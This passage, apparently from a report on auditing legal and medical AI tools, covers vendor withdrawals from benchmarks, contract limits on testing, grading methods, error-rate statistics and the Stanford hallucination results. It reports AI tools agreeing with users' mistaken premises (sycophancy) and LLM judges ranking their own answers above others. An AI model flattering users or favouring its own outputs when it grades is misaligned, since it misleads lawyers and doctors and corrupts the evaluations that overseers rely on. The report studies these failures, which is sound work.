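Vals AI avoids most of these obstacles by testing only products whose vendors agree. Its co-founder Rayan Krishnan called persuading everyone to take part a "diplomatic mission" in Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). The first report appeared in February 2025 and covered seven tasks, such as summarizing documents and marking up contracts. The second, in October, covered legal research. Law firms wrote the questions, and Vals compared the products with human lawyers.

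The terms are generous to vendors. In the first study, each vendor chose which tasks to compete on and could withdraw from any task, or from the whole study, at any time before publication. Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* lists the vendors that withdrew.

| Vendor | February 2025 (seven tasks) | October 2025 (legal research) |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Scores for four tasks | Did not opt in |
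| LexisNexis | Withdrew from three tasks, no scores | Did not opt in |
| vLex | Scores for five tasks, withdrew from one | Agreed, then withdrew |
| Harvey | Scores for six tasks, withdrew from one | Not included |
| Vecflow | Scores for five tasks | Not included |
| Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage, OpenAI | Not included | Scores published |

LexisNexis withdrew in February, after Vals had written the report. The company told Artificial Lawyer that a major upgrade to Lexis+ AI had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate." At that point it was still signed up for the research test that Vals had postponed. Some other vendors said they had never heard of the first study, and Vals put out an open call for participants, as reported by Ambrogi (2025) in *Vals AI Issues Open Call for Vendors to Participate*.

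None of the three biggest legal research companies appears in the October results. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis confirmed they had not opted in but gave no reason. vLex said that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise AI tools. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one "big player" took part and then did not want its results shown. That company may have been vLex.

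Vals tests are not independent audits in the sense used here, because Vals cannot publish a score without the vendor's consent. Vals also discloses that at least one participant is a customer. However, vendors never saw the questions in advance, and the lawyers and librarians who graded the research answers did not know which product had written them. The main problem is that vendors can withhold their scores from readers.

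### How withdrawals change a ranking

Suppose a tool's true score is 75, but luck with the questions and graders moves the measured score up or down, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the vendor always publishes, its published scores will average 75 over many tests. If it withdraws whenever the score is below 75, they will average about 78, even though the product is no better. This happens even if nobody cheats and Vals grades every answer fairly.

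Withdrawals also put pressure on the remaining vendors to leave. A tool that ranks fourth out of six looks respectable, but it ranks last if the vendors of the bottom two withdraw.

Vendor withdrawals can keep results from readers, as one task in the February report shows. The summary says Harvey opted into six of the seven tasks, but the detailed list of participants says it opted into all seven and withdrew from one, research in EDGAR, the US government's database of company filings. Only Vecflow's tool remained in that task, and it did worse than the human lawyers. Outsiders can't tell whether Harvey withdrew because it did even worse or for some other reason. Vals named the companies that withdrew in the February report, but the October report says only that vendors who had opted into legal research earlier "chose not to be included," and readers had to learn the names from journalists.

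It is harder to say how vendors who never enter affect the results than how those who withdraw do. Artificial Lawyer suggests that the big brands have more to lose, since falling even 1% short of a competitor could embarrass them. A startup gains from any decent score. If so, the big companies might stay out even with excellent products. The October finding that legal tools barely beat ChatGPT covers three small companies, so it is weak evidence about Westlaw or Lexis in either direction.

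*There is no free benchmark*, a July 2026 paper by Guha, Zhang and colleagues that shares two authors with the Stanford audit, describes a similar problem with Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of chatbots based on users' votes. A few favored companies could privately test many variants of a model and publish only the best one. Meta entered a version that differed from the one it released to the public. Guha and colleagues don't recommend testing only the most popular products, because this would deny smaller companies the chance to show that theirs are better.

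### What the contracts forbid

Someone who has an account can test a tool without asking, but the contract may prohibit it. Thomson Reuters terms published with a British government contract bar customers from using the company's property to create "competitive products" or letting any third party "access, use or benefit from" it, unless the agreement expressly permits it. Testing a product does not create a competing one, but a researcher who borrows a law firm's login is clearly a third party, and one could argue that everyone who reads the published answers benefits from the company's property. A cautious university lawyer might well advise against such testing.

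A vendor's terms can also change during a test. The latest version of LexisNexis' *General Terms and Conditions* (2026) took effect on 5 June 2026, and the announcement at the top of the web page counts as formal notice to customers. Auditors therefore have reason to save a dated copy of the terms with the tool's answers.

Database companies began restricting the publication of test results decades ago. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues published speed tests of several database systems, and Oracle's did badly. Oracle then changed its license to prohibit customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission. Other companies copied this "DeWitt clause," and for years academics published comparisons that gave products anonymous names like "System X." Some vendors have since dropped the clause, including Databricks, a data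 company, in 2021.

Courts have not settled whether a vendor can enforce a clause that bars customers from publishing test results. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, from using a clause that barred customers from publishing reviews or benchmark results without its consent. But the court objected to the misleading wording of that clause and did not rule out all such clauses. The federal Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that stop people from publishing reviews, including performance assessments. It protects individuals who had no chance to negotiate, so a law firm or university with a negotiated subscription probably cannot rely on it.

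Vendors seldom need to go to court to stop an audit, because they can close the tester's account and leave the work unfinished. Even Vals had a mild version of this problem. Near the end of grading, it discovered that one question named the wrong jurisdiction, but the vendors had already revoked its API access, so it had to drop the question.

### Why vendors say no

Some of the vendors' reasons for restricting access are good. Their databases are valuable, and competitors do try to gain access to them. Thomson Reuters sued the startup Ross Intelligence in 2020, accusing it of using Westlaw material to build a rival research tool. In 2025 OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical, a competitor, alleging that it had used a doctor's credentials to get into the product and extract its hidden instructions. When a stranger asks to send thousands of questions, a vendor can't easily tell whether the request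 comes from a researcher or a rival. But this argument is much weaker when the request comes from a known university team that has published its questions and plan in advance.

Thomson Reuters also objects to unrealistic tests. Colbert asked for "realistic, real-world queries" and for testers to use products for their intended purpose, and the company wants the industry to help set benchmarks and definitions. Thomson Reuters was right that Ask Practical Law AI was a poor choice for questions about case law. But it did not take part in the October 2025 Vals study, which met most of these demands. Law firms supplied the questions, and Vals accepted only products that customers already used for US legal research. vLex's complaint has more support. Vals concedes that it asked each question in a single prompt, with no follow-ups or added context, which is not how lawyers usually work. It also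 concedes that it did not use the products' workflow features.

Dahn said in 2024 that Thomson Reuters encourages customers to test its products against others for accuracy, and that many had chosen Westlaw after side-by-side tests. These tests might be careful, but customers rarely publish them, and the company presumably hears less from those who chose another product.

### Protecting testers

In March 2024 a group of AI researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed that AI companies offer a legal and technical "safe harbor" to people who test AI systems in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who follow accepted rules for reporting what they find, and not to suspend their accounts. Since 2022 the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. That policy may not cover reliability audits,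 because a tool that gets an appeal deadline wrong does not have a security flaw in the usual sense. In October 2024 the Library of Congress declined to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI from the ban on breaking digital locks.

A safe harbor would help testers who already have an account. It would not have helped the Stanford team much, because Thomson Reuters never threatened to sue but declined to provide access. When a vendor refuses access, someone has to be able to make it take part, or at least make its absence embarrassing.

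Guha and colleagues call a market "legible" if the public can find out how well its products perform, and they conclude that the legal AI market is not. Their least expensive option is to fund small academic studies on narrow subjects. With more money, an industry consortium could do the testing. The most expensive option follows the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests face recognition software. Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (July 2026) presented NIST as a candidate for testing legal AI as well.

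This model addresses several of the vendors' objections. In the face recognition program, developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on images the developers have never seen. A government agency is not a competitor, the test material stays private, and the software version stays fixed. Legal research tools would be harder to hand over, because they depend on huge licensed archives and usually run on the vendor's own servers. NIST might have to send its questions to those servers, where the vendor could read them and change the product during the test. Vendors could also decline to take part unless large customers or courts insisted on it.

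## Choosing the questions, grading the answers and computing the error rate

Once auditors have an account, they can use questions from professional exams, deliberately difficult questions written by researchers, or questions from records of what professionals have asked. A tool's score on one kind of question may not predict its score on another.

### Exam questions

Exam questions are easy to grade because they come with agreed answers. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford copied 20 of their 202 questions from a bar exam preparation course. They graded the whole written answer, not just the final choice, so a tool could not pass by using an invented rule to reach the right result.

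But an exam question supplies the relevant facts in a paragraph and has one right answer. A lawyer in a live dispute often doesn't know which facts matter, and the courts may disagree. Exam scores can also depend heavily on how many guesses the grader allows. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 only about the first 40 words of difficult hospital cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which typically run to about 1,080 words. The model's list of ten possible diagnoses included the right one in 42% of cases, and its first choice was right in 12%.

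### Questions designed to be hard

The Stanford team wrote or adapted most of its questions, without knowing which ones the tools would fail. Eighty covered general legal research, including the exam questions. Seventy depended on place or date, such as a point on which federal appeals courts disagree or a rule that had recently changed. Thirty asked for plain facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have fallen on solar panels.

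Dahn of Thomson Reuters complained that customers rarely or never ask some of these questions. But accuracy was highest on the questions with false premises and lower on the kinds that lawyers ask at work, so dropping the false-premise questions would probably have lowered the products' scores.

A set of hard questions is a good test of a company's claim to have solved hallucination. That claim covers every question a lawyer might reasonably ask, so failures on a third of a reasonable set refute it, even if the set is unusual. Magesh and colleagues say their purpose was to test such claims, and they warn that their figure is not an unbiased estimate of the error rate in everyday use.

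Suppose a tool gets 5% of routine questions wrong and 35% of hard ones. A test with equal numbers of each will give an error rate of 20%. At a firm where nine questions in ten are routine, the rate will be 8%. Both figures are correct, and they differ only because the mix of questions is different.

The error rate on a hard set of questions does give a minimum for the everyday rate. If one everyday question in ten resembles the Stanford ones, then Westlaw's tool, which hallucinated on a third of them in May 2024, would have hallucinated on at least 3% of everyday questions, even if it made no errors on the rest. A firm that asked 200 questions a week would have received at least six hallucinated answers a week.

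Only the vendors know the real mix of questions that users ask, and that mix keeps changing. Magesh and colleagues point out that it depends partly on audits and advertising. Lawyers who read that a tool is unreliable may stop asking it difficult questions, and its error rate in everyday use would then fall without any change to the product.

### Questions that users have asked

Two medical studies used questions that doctors had asked at work. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) takes its question set, Real-POCQi, from a week of OpenEvidence's logs in June. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, New York University's hospital system, had typed into the hospital's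 private version of GPT.

Questions like these are the best evidence about everyday use, but Real-POCQi is not a random sample of it. The sampling plan set a quota of 100 questions from each of 36 specialties, half of them with details about a patient. It excluded follow-up questions, which are a normal part of using a chatbot. Claude Opus 4.6 then reworded every question slightly to protect privacy. The final set contains the 620 of these 3,600 questions for which a doctor rated at least one pair of answers.

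The source of the questions may also favor a product. The New York University team found that general-purpose models did better than the specialized tools on questions from a GPT system, while Feng and colleagues found that OpenEvidence did better than the general-purpose models on questions from OpenEvidence. This could be a coincidence, and the studies also differed in graders and scoring. But a doctor with both kinds of tool may well take different questions to each, and OpenEvidence has presumably tuned its product to the questions it receives. When Feng and colleagues repeated their comparison on 187 questions from HealthBench, a public test built by OpenAI, OpenEvidence still led, but its margin of wins over losses on accuracy shrank from 25 percentage points to 14.

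Feng and colleagues needed OpenEvidence's help to get its logs, and the company also ran the survey and paid the doctors who graded the answers. The New York University team avoided this dependence because the hospital held its own records. A large law firm could also use its own records of the questions its lawyers have typed into a research tool, if it could remove confidential details.

### Fixing the plan in advance

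A tester who picks questions after seeing the answers can produce almost any error rate. Suppose a tool fails 40 of 400 draft questions, or 10%. If the tester keeps all 40 failures and 162 of the successes, the tool fails about 20% of the resulting 202-question test. A vendor could instead drop the failures and advertise a rate near zero.

Preregistration, which means publishing the questions and the analysis plan before running the test, keeps testers from changing either after seeing the results. The Stanford team registered its questions with the Open Science Foundation two months before it could test the Westlaw tool, so it could not have chosen them to make that product in particular look bad. A tester can still preregister a lopsided set of questions.

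The analysis needs the same discipline. Feng and colleagues specified theirs before seeing the data, and their statistician didn't know which system was which. They reported nine versions of the analysis, each covering four systems and five qualities, or 180 results in total. Even if the systems had all been equally good, about nine of the 180 would have passed the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance. The team had named 20 of the results as primary, and those deserve the most weight.

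### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or their answers. The model can then do well on the test from memory.

The first draft of the New York University study used 1,000 questions from two public sets, HealthBench and MedQA. The MedQA questions imitate the US medical licensing exam. The journal's referees, whose reports appear in the study's *Peer Review File*, objected that the general-purpose models could have trained on both sets. One referee added that public tests partly measure how new a model is, which favors general-purpose models because their makers update them more often. In response, the team added the 100 hospital questions, which had never been public. The general-purpose models still came out ahead, so memorized answers probably don't explain their lead.

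To avoid testing GPT-5 on cases it had seen in training, Buckley and colleagues used hospital cases published in 2025 or later, after its training data ended, and other cases that had never been online. Recent material is a good safeguard for a model working on its own, but a weaker one for a tool with retrieval, which can look up an article published yesterday. An auditor testing such a tool has to keep the answers off the internet and out of the vendor's database.

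Feng and colleagues released all their questions, answers and ratings, which lets others check the work. But future models may be trained on them, which would make the test a less reliable measure of those models' accuracy.

### Who grades, and what they can see

Real questions seldom come with an answer key, so experts have to judge the answers. Ideally they would not know which product wrote which answer, because a doctor who likes OpenEvidence may grade its answers more leniently.

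Feng and colleagues showed doctors two answers side by side in identical formatting, in random order and without product names. Because each product cites in its own style, which a doctor might recognize, the team showed two thirds of the doctors the text alone and the rest the text with its citations. Removing the citations protected the blinding but hid one of the main selling points of specialized tools. Doctors who saw no citations still had to rate which answer was easier to verify, and some of those ratings must have been guesses. OpenEvidence's margin on this question was 26 points without citations and 60 points with them. Its citations may have been that much better, or doctors may have recognized the product from them.

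In Real-POCQi, the median doctor took 127 seconds to read two answers and rate them on five qualities, which left little time to open a cited study. The Stanford graders had to check whether each source supported the sentence that cited it. Real-POCQi's "accuracy" is therefore closer to a specialist's informed impression than to a count of errors.

The doctors were also volunteers. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 of them completed the evaluation. Each rated questions from their own specialty, an advantage over the New York University study, where 12 physicians graded questions from any field.

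### Rubrics and head-to-head comparison

A grader can score each answer against a list of criteria (a rubric) or choose the better of two answers. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with 51 practicing lawyers on 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers under instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate, so the researchers knew which answer was supposed to be better.

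Lawyers who compared two answers picked the intended winner 67% of the time. Rubric scores favored the intended winner 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the team pooled the judgments for each task, the ranking from head-to-head comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, against 0.15 for the rubrics. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for filling in a rubric.

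Much of this advantage may come from length, since the better answers were usually longer. The researchers rewrote some of the weaker answers to be longer than the better ones and asked lawyers to judge 300 such pairs. They estimated that about two thirds of the head-to-head method's edge over chance was associated with length. On that estimate, the method would pick the intended winner about 56% of the time without the effect of length, hardly better than the rubrics. But thorough legal work is often longer, and length may have raised the rubric scores too. The rubrics came from the legal AI company Harvey, and better rubrics might have picked the intended winner more often.

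Feng and colleagues cite this study as a reason for choosing head-to-head comparison. Their own results also varied with answer length, as all four systems won on accuracy more often than they lost when their answer was the longer one.

The more serious drawback of head-to-head comparison for an audit of a reliability claim is that it gives no error rate. It can show that one tool beats another, but the better of two wrong answers still wins. Checking a claim such as "90% accurate" requires someone to mark each answer against a standard.

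### How often graders agree

If two experts mark the same answer differently, at least part of the score reflects who did the marking. Percentage agreement is the simplest measure, but two graders who mark at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works for more than two graders.

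In the Stanford audit, a fourth reviewer regraded 48 of the answers using only the written instructions. The new labels matched the original ones for 41 answers (85.4%), compared with about 37% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.77. This is good agreement for complex legal answers, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%.

| Study | What graders marked | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
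|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | Accurate, incomplete or hallucinated | 85.4% identical | Kappa 0.77 |
| Vishwanath and colleagues | Four qualities, each from 1 to 4 | 89–95% within one point | Alpha 0.10–0.20 |
| Vishwanath and colleagues | The same marks, reduced to acceptable or unacceptable | About 78–92% identical | Adjusted kappa 0.55–0.83 |
| Feng and colleagues | Preference on a five-point scale, four qualities | 74–77% within one point | Weighted kappa 0.23–0.38 |
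| Feng and colleagues | The same scale, for ease of verifying | 74–77% within one point | Weighted kappa 0.09 |

The raw agreement figures for the two medical studies are less impressive than they look. Two people who picked marks at random on a five-point scale would land within one point of each other 52% of the time, so 74% to 77% is a modest improvement on chance. In the New York University study, the average marks for all six systems lay between 3.2 and 3.6 out of 4. When most marks are a 3 or a 4, nearly all of them will be within a point of each other, even if the graders disagree about which answers are better.

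Graders agree much more when the question is simpler. The New York University doctors often disagreed about whether an answer deserved a 3 or a 4, but much less about whether it was acceptable. The adjusted kappa for yes-or-no questions like this assumes that chance agreement is 50%, which makes it unreliable for rare events. The doctors scored 0.86 on flagging harmful answers, but two graders who each flagged 4% of answers at random would score about 0.85, because they would both leave most answers unflagged. The 0.86 is therefore weak evidence that the doctors could agree on which answers were harmful.

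Real-POCQi's low kappa for ease of verification may be partly due to hiding the citations. Feng and colleagues call the other kappas "moderate to high," but on the scale researchers most often use, 0.21 to 0.40 is only "fair."

### What disagreement does to a ranking

Graders who often disagree can still separate better systems from worse ones, though their marks may not settle the exact order. If their mistakes are random and unrelated to which product they are reading, the mistakes average out over many answers. Each system in the New York University study received 300 sets of marks, and all 12 doctors ranked the general-purpose models above the specialized tools, even though they often disagreed about individual answers. Within each group, the systems' averages were too close to separate.

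Random grading mistakes also shrink the measured gaps between products. Suppose tool A gives the better answer to 60% of questions and tool B to 40%, but the graders guess at random on half of them. Tool A will then win 55% of the comparisons and tool B 45%. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 10, and the auditor needs about four times as many questions to detect it.

Grading mistakes also inflate low error rates, and they make up a larger share of the measured rate when the tool is more accurate. If graders wrongly fail 5% of good answers and wrongly pass 5% of bad ones, a tool with a true error rate of 2% will appear to have a rate of nearly 7%, while one with a true rate of 33% will appear to have a rate of about 35%.

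Mistakes that graders share are worse than individual ones because adding more graders does not remove them. If all the doctors doing the grading prefer long, confident answers, adding a thousand doctors with the same preference will not correct the bias, so high agreement does not prove that the grades are accurate.

### Language models as judges

Expert grading is slow, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answers of other models. Magesh and colleagues ruled this out for their audit because checking whether a case supports a claim needed a human reader. Medical researchers have adopted LLM judges widely. The 2026 review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found 13 studies that compared a judge's marks with experts' marks. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. These figures depend on which experts' marks are used as the standard. In one study,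 a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

Feng and colleagues gave three models the same task as their doctors, with the same questions and pairs of unnamed answers. The models usually agreed with the doctors about which system was best, but their rankings diverged below first place. The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Ranking four systems on five qualities involves 30 pairwise orderings, and the published averages correspond to the counts in the last column.

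| Judge (June 2026) | Average tau with the doctors | Orderings that matched the doctors' |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 19 of 30 |
| All three judges combined | −0.07 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.20 | 12 of 30 |

GPT-5.5 did worse than a coin toss, largely because it favored its own answers, even though it saw no names and the doctors had rated those answers lowest on all five qualities. Combining the three judges was less accurate than using either Gemini or Claude alone. All of the judges also reported larger gaps between the systems than the doctors did.

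A later study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the bias is widespread. Eight models answered the 620 Real-POCQi questions, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question. Because a model's own answer may really be the best, the study compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank from the other seven. All eight models favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The gap was nearly three places for GPT-5.6 Sol, and even the two Qwen models, whose answers usually came last, ranked their own slightly higher than the other models did.

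The judges favored their own answers even when the names were hidden, and revealing the names slightly weakened the effect. Removing the rubric did not help much either, since seven of the eight judges still favored themselves on a sample of 100 questions. They may be favoring their own style. Longer answers also ranked higher, by about 1.3 places for each doubling of length. Physicians have not finished grading the same answers, so the study shows that the judges are biased relative to one another but not which of them is closest to a doctor's opinion.

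Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference when they tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 as judges of clinical reasoning. Ansari's study did find self-preference, but it was clearest in rankings, whereas Buckley's judges scored answers against a published rubric. On rubric scores, four of Ansari's eight models rated their own answers higher than the other judges did, two rated them about the same, and two rated them lower. Self-preference probably matters most when a judge has to choose among several acceptable answers.

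A model can be unbiased as a judge and still grade poorly. On a set of cases with a demanding 19-point rubric, two physicians agreed on 67% of the answers. Gemini agreed with the physicians on 68%, but GPT-5 agreed on only 30% and Claude on 28%, and none of the three was reliable across all five tasks. The researchers then trained a smaller model on between 2 and 46 physician-scored cases per task. On three of the five tasks, it agreed with the physicians at least as well as they agreed with one another. This is encouraging for auditors who can have experts grade a small sample, but the model learned to imitate a particular group of physicians, including any leniency they had.

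LLM judges were also lenient in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), where four of them graded 50 answers to questions that lacked important clinical facts. All four accepted more answers than the stricter of two clinicians did, so even perfect agreement among the judges would not have shown that they were strict enough.

The referees of the New York University study objected that its first draft used a test and a grader (GPT-4.1) made by OpenAI, whose GPT-5 was one of the top systems. The team replaced the grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but all three were also among the systems being tested. A referee said that the doctors' grades should be the main evidence, and the team agreed.

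### How precise is an error rate?

Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 34 of the 202 Stanford questions, or 17%. Another 202 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different count. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty, as a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. For an error rate *p* measured on *n* questions, the usual approximation is

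*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

which gives a margin of about 5 points here. The Wilson method, which is more reliable for low rates, puts the interval at about 12% to 23%. For Westlaw's tool, which hallucinated on 66 questions, or 33%, the interval is about 27% to 39%.

The 16-point difference between these two products, with an interval of roughly 8 to 24 points, was therefore almost certainly real for questions like these. The evidence that Westlaw's tool hallucinated less than GPT-4 is weaker. GPT-4's rate was 43%, and the interval for the 10-point difference runs from about 1 to 20 points. Magesh and colleagues found no significant difference between the two once they set aside the questions that a tool did not answer.

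Results for small groups of questions are much less certain. A tool that failed on 4 of the 22 false-premise questions would have a measured error rate of 18%, with an interval of about 7% to 39%.

These intervals account only for sampling error, not for graders' mistakes, changes to the product during the test, or differences between the Stanford questions and the ones lawyers ask every day. Several ratings of the same answer also provide less information than the same number of ratings of different answers. Feng and colleagues allowed for this by resampling questions instead of ratings to calculate their intervals, and they repeated the calculation by resampling the doctors.

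### Telling two tools apart

An auditor can calculate in advance how many questions a comparison needs. To tell an error rate *p*₁ from an error rate *p*₂, the approximate number per tool is

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices, a 5% risk of declaring a difference that does not exist and an 80% chance (or "power") of detecting one that does. Distinguishing a 10% error rate from a 15% one takes about 685 questions per tool, or roughly 2,700 answers for experts to grade across four products. With only 202 questions, an audit would miss this difference about two times in three, and a vendor could truthfully report that testers had found no significant difference between its tool and a competitor's.

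Giving every tool the same questions can somewhat reduce the number of questions needed, if the tools tend to fail on the same ones. Head-to-head comparison needs fewer still. Ansari and colleagues calculated that about 114 comparisons would be enough to detect, with 90% power, that one side wins 65% of the time. But such a comparison doesn't measure either tool's error rate.

### When a test finds no errors

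If a tool made no errors on 202 questions, its true error rate could still be above zero. A tool with error rate *p* answers *n* questions without a mistake with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A perfect score on the 202-question Stanford test would therefore have ruled out only error rates above about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level.

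The rule requires more checked answers as the claimed error rate gets smaller. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company that sells AI summaries to hospitals, advertised fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000. To support that rate, a company would need about 300,000 checked answers with no such errors. If it found one, it would need about 474,000 in total. At ten minutes per answer, checking 300,000 would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person.

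Software could check the answers faster, but its own mistakes would limit what the audit could show. A checker that wrongly flagged one good answer in a thousand would raise about 300 false alarms, and a person would have to review them all to find the three or fewer real errors that the claim allows. If the checker caught only half of the real errors, the audit would need twice as many clean answers, or 600,000.

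## What audits of legal research tools found

Two studies supply most of the public evidence about AI legal research tools. The Stanford audit tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in spring 2024, and they performed poorly. Vals AI's study tested three smaller products and ChatGPT in July 2025, with the vendors' consent, and these tools performed much better. Neither study tested the versions lawyers use today.

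### The Stanford results

Magesh and colleagues put the same 202 preregistered questions to three legal tools and to GPT-4, which had no database to search. They graded each answer as accurate, incomplete (a refusal or a correct answer without a source) or hallucinated. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the 2025 journal version. Earlier summaries differ by about a percentage point, partly because the researchers rechecked every hallucination when they added Westlaw.

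| Tool and test date | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI, March–April 2024 | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, May 2024 | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI, March–April 2024 | 20% | 63% | 17% |
| GPT-4 without retrieval, March–April 2024 | 49% | 8% | 43% |

All three legal tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, but only Lexis+ AI answered accurately more often. The other two avoided some of GPT-4's errors by leaving more questions without a usable answer.

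These averages don't show the large differences between kinds of question. The next table gives the number of questions of each kind that led to a hallucination, summed from the researchers' counts.

| Kind of question | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research (80) | 16 | 27 | 11 | 34 |
| Specific to a place or date (70) | 13 | 29 | 18 | 34 |
| False premise (22) | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
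| Factual recall (30) | 1 | 5 | 4 | 17 |

Practical Law's low counts owe a lot to refusals. On the false-premise questions, for example, it gave 20 incomplete answers out of 22.

Retrieval helped most where a model was unlikely to have learned the answer in training. Forty of the questions concerned disagreements between federal appeals courts, recent changes in the law, or the local rules of federal trial courts. GPT-4 hallucinated on 27 of these, Westlaw's tool on 15 and Lexis+ AI on 6.

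The database helped much less with well-known law. Fifty questions asked for either a settled rule, such as the four factors of fair use in copyright, or the answer to a question that the Supreme Court had decided between 2000 and 2019. GPT-4 hallucinated on 8 of them, Lexis+ AI on 7 and Westlaw's tool on 23. The exact numbers are weak evidence because these groups are small and the researchers did not define them in advance. But *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) also notes that hallucination can vary substantially with the type of legal question, which is a good reason to distrust any single rate.

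Two results are hard to reconcile with what the vendors sell. The researchers gave looking up the year of a decision as an example of a task where retrieval should help. Westlaw's tool answered none of the ten questions of this kind accurately, while GPT-4, without retrieval, got eight right. Another 20 questions asked how one Supreme Court decision had treated an earlier one, for instance by following or overruling it. The researchers took the correct answers from LexisNexis's own Shepard's data, yet Lexis+ AI answered 8 of the 20 accurately. Westlaw's tool answered 2 accurately, although its owner sells a rival citation service, KeyCite. Presumably neither assistant was consulting its company's citation service for these questions.

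### Where the answers went wrong

The legal tools list the documents they retrieved, but not the exact passages that the model received. The researchers compared these lists with the answers to work out the likely causes of each hallucination. A hallucination could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
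| Poor retrieval (the search missed the most relevant sources) | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority (wrong court, place or statute, or overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error (the model drew the wrong conclusion from the text) | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Sycophancy (the model agreed with the user's mistake) | 6% | 0% | 3% |

These are shares of each tool's hallucinations, and Westlaw's tool had nearly twice as many as Lexis+ AI. In counts, poor retrieval contributed to about 16 hallucinations by Lexis+ AI and 13 by Westlaw's tool, inapplicable authority to about 13 and 15, and reasoning errors to about 10 and 40. So the two companies' searches seem to have failed about equally often, and nearly all of the gap between the products came from how the models used the documents. Westlaw's longer answers also gave its model more chances to make mistakes.

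When retrieval failed, the software had often searched for the wrong thing. One bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit against an airline over a fatal crash. The answer depended on negligence law, but Ask Practical Law AI retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine," a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal trials, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, a different concept with a similar name.

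Westlaw's tool cited the relevant case, *Robers v. United States*, but misstated its holding. Benjamin Robers had taken part in a mortgage fraud, and the banks ended up with the houses that secured the loans. Federal law made him repay what the banks had lost, minus the value of any part of their property that they had got back. He argued that the banks got part of it back when they took the houses, so the houses' value at that point should be subtracted, rather than the lower price they later sold for. The Supreme Court rejected this in 2014 because the banks had lost money, not houses. Westlaw's tool stated that *Robers* had established the opposite, that receiving the collateral counts as returning part of the loan money. A defense lawyer who trusted the answer would have cited *Robers* in support of an argument that the decision rejects.

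Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake with a California case. In *In re Arturo D.* (2002), the state's supreme court allowed police to search parts of a car for identification without a warrant if the driver could not produce any. It overruled that decision in *People v. Lopez* (2019). Lexis+ AI presented the *Arturo D.* rule as current law and cited *Lopez* for it. *Lopez* is a real case and still good law, so an automatic check of the citation would find nothing wrong. A lawyer who relied on the answer without reading *Lopez* might have dropped a good challenge to an illegal search.

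In many answers, Westlaw's tool also stated a rule from an overruled or reversed decision but gave no citation for the rule, which the researchers consider dangerous. They suspect that the software wrote the text first, added citations afterwards, and left out any case that KeyCite had marked with a red flag, which warns that the case is no longer good law on at least one point. If so, a safeguard against citing bad law kept users from seeing where the rule came from.

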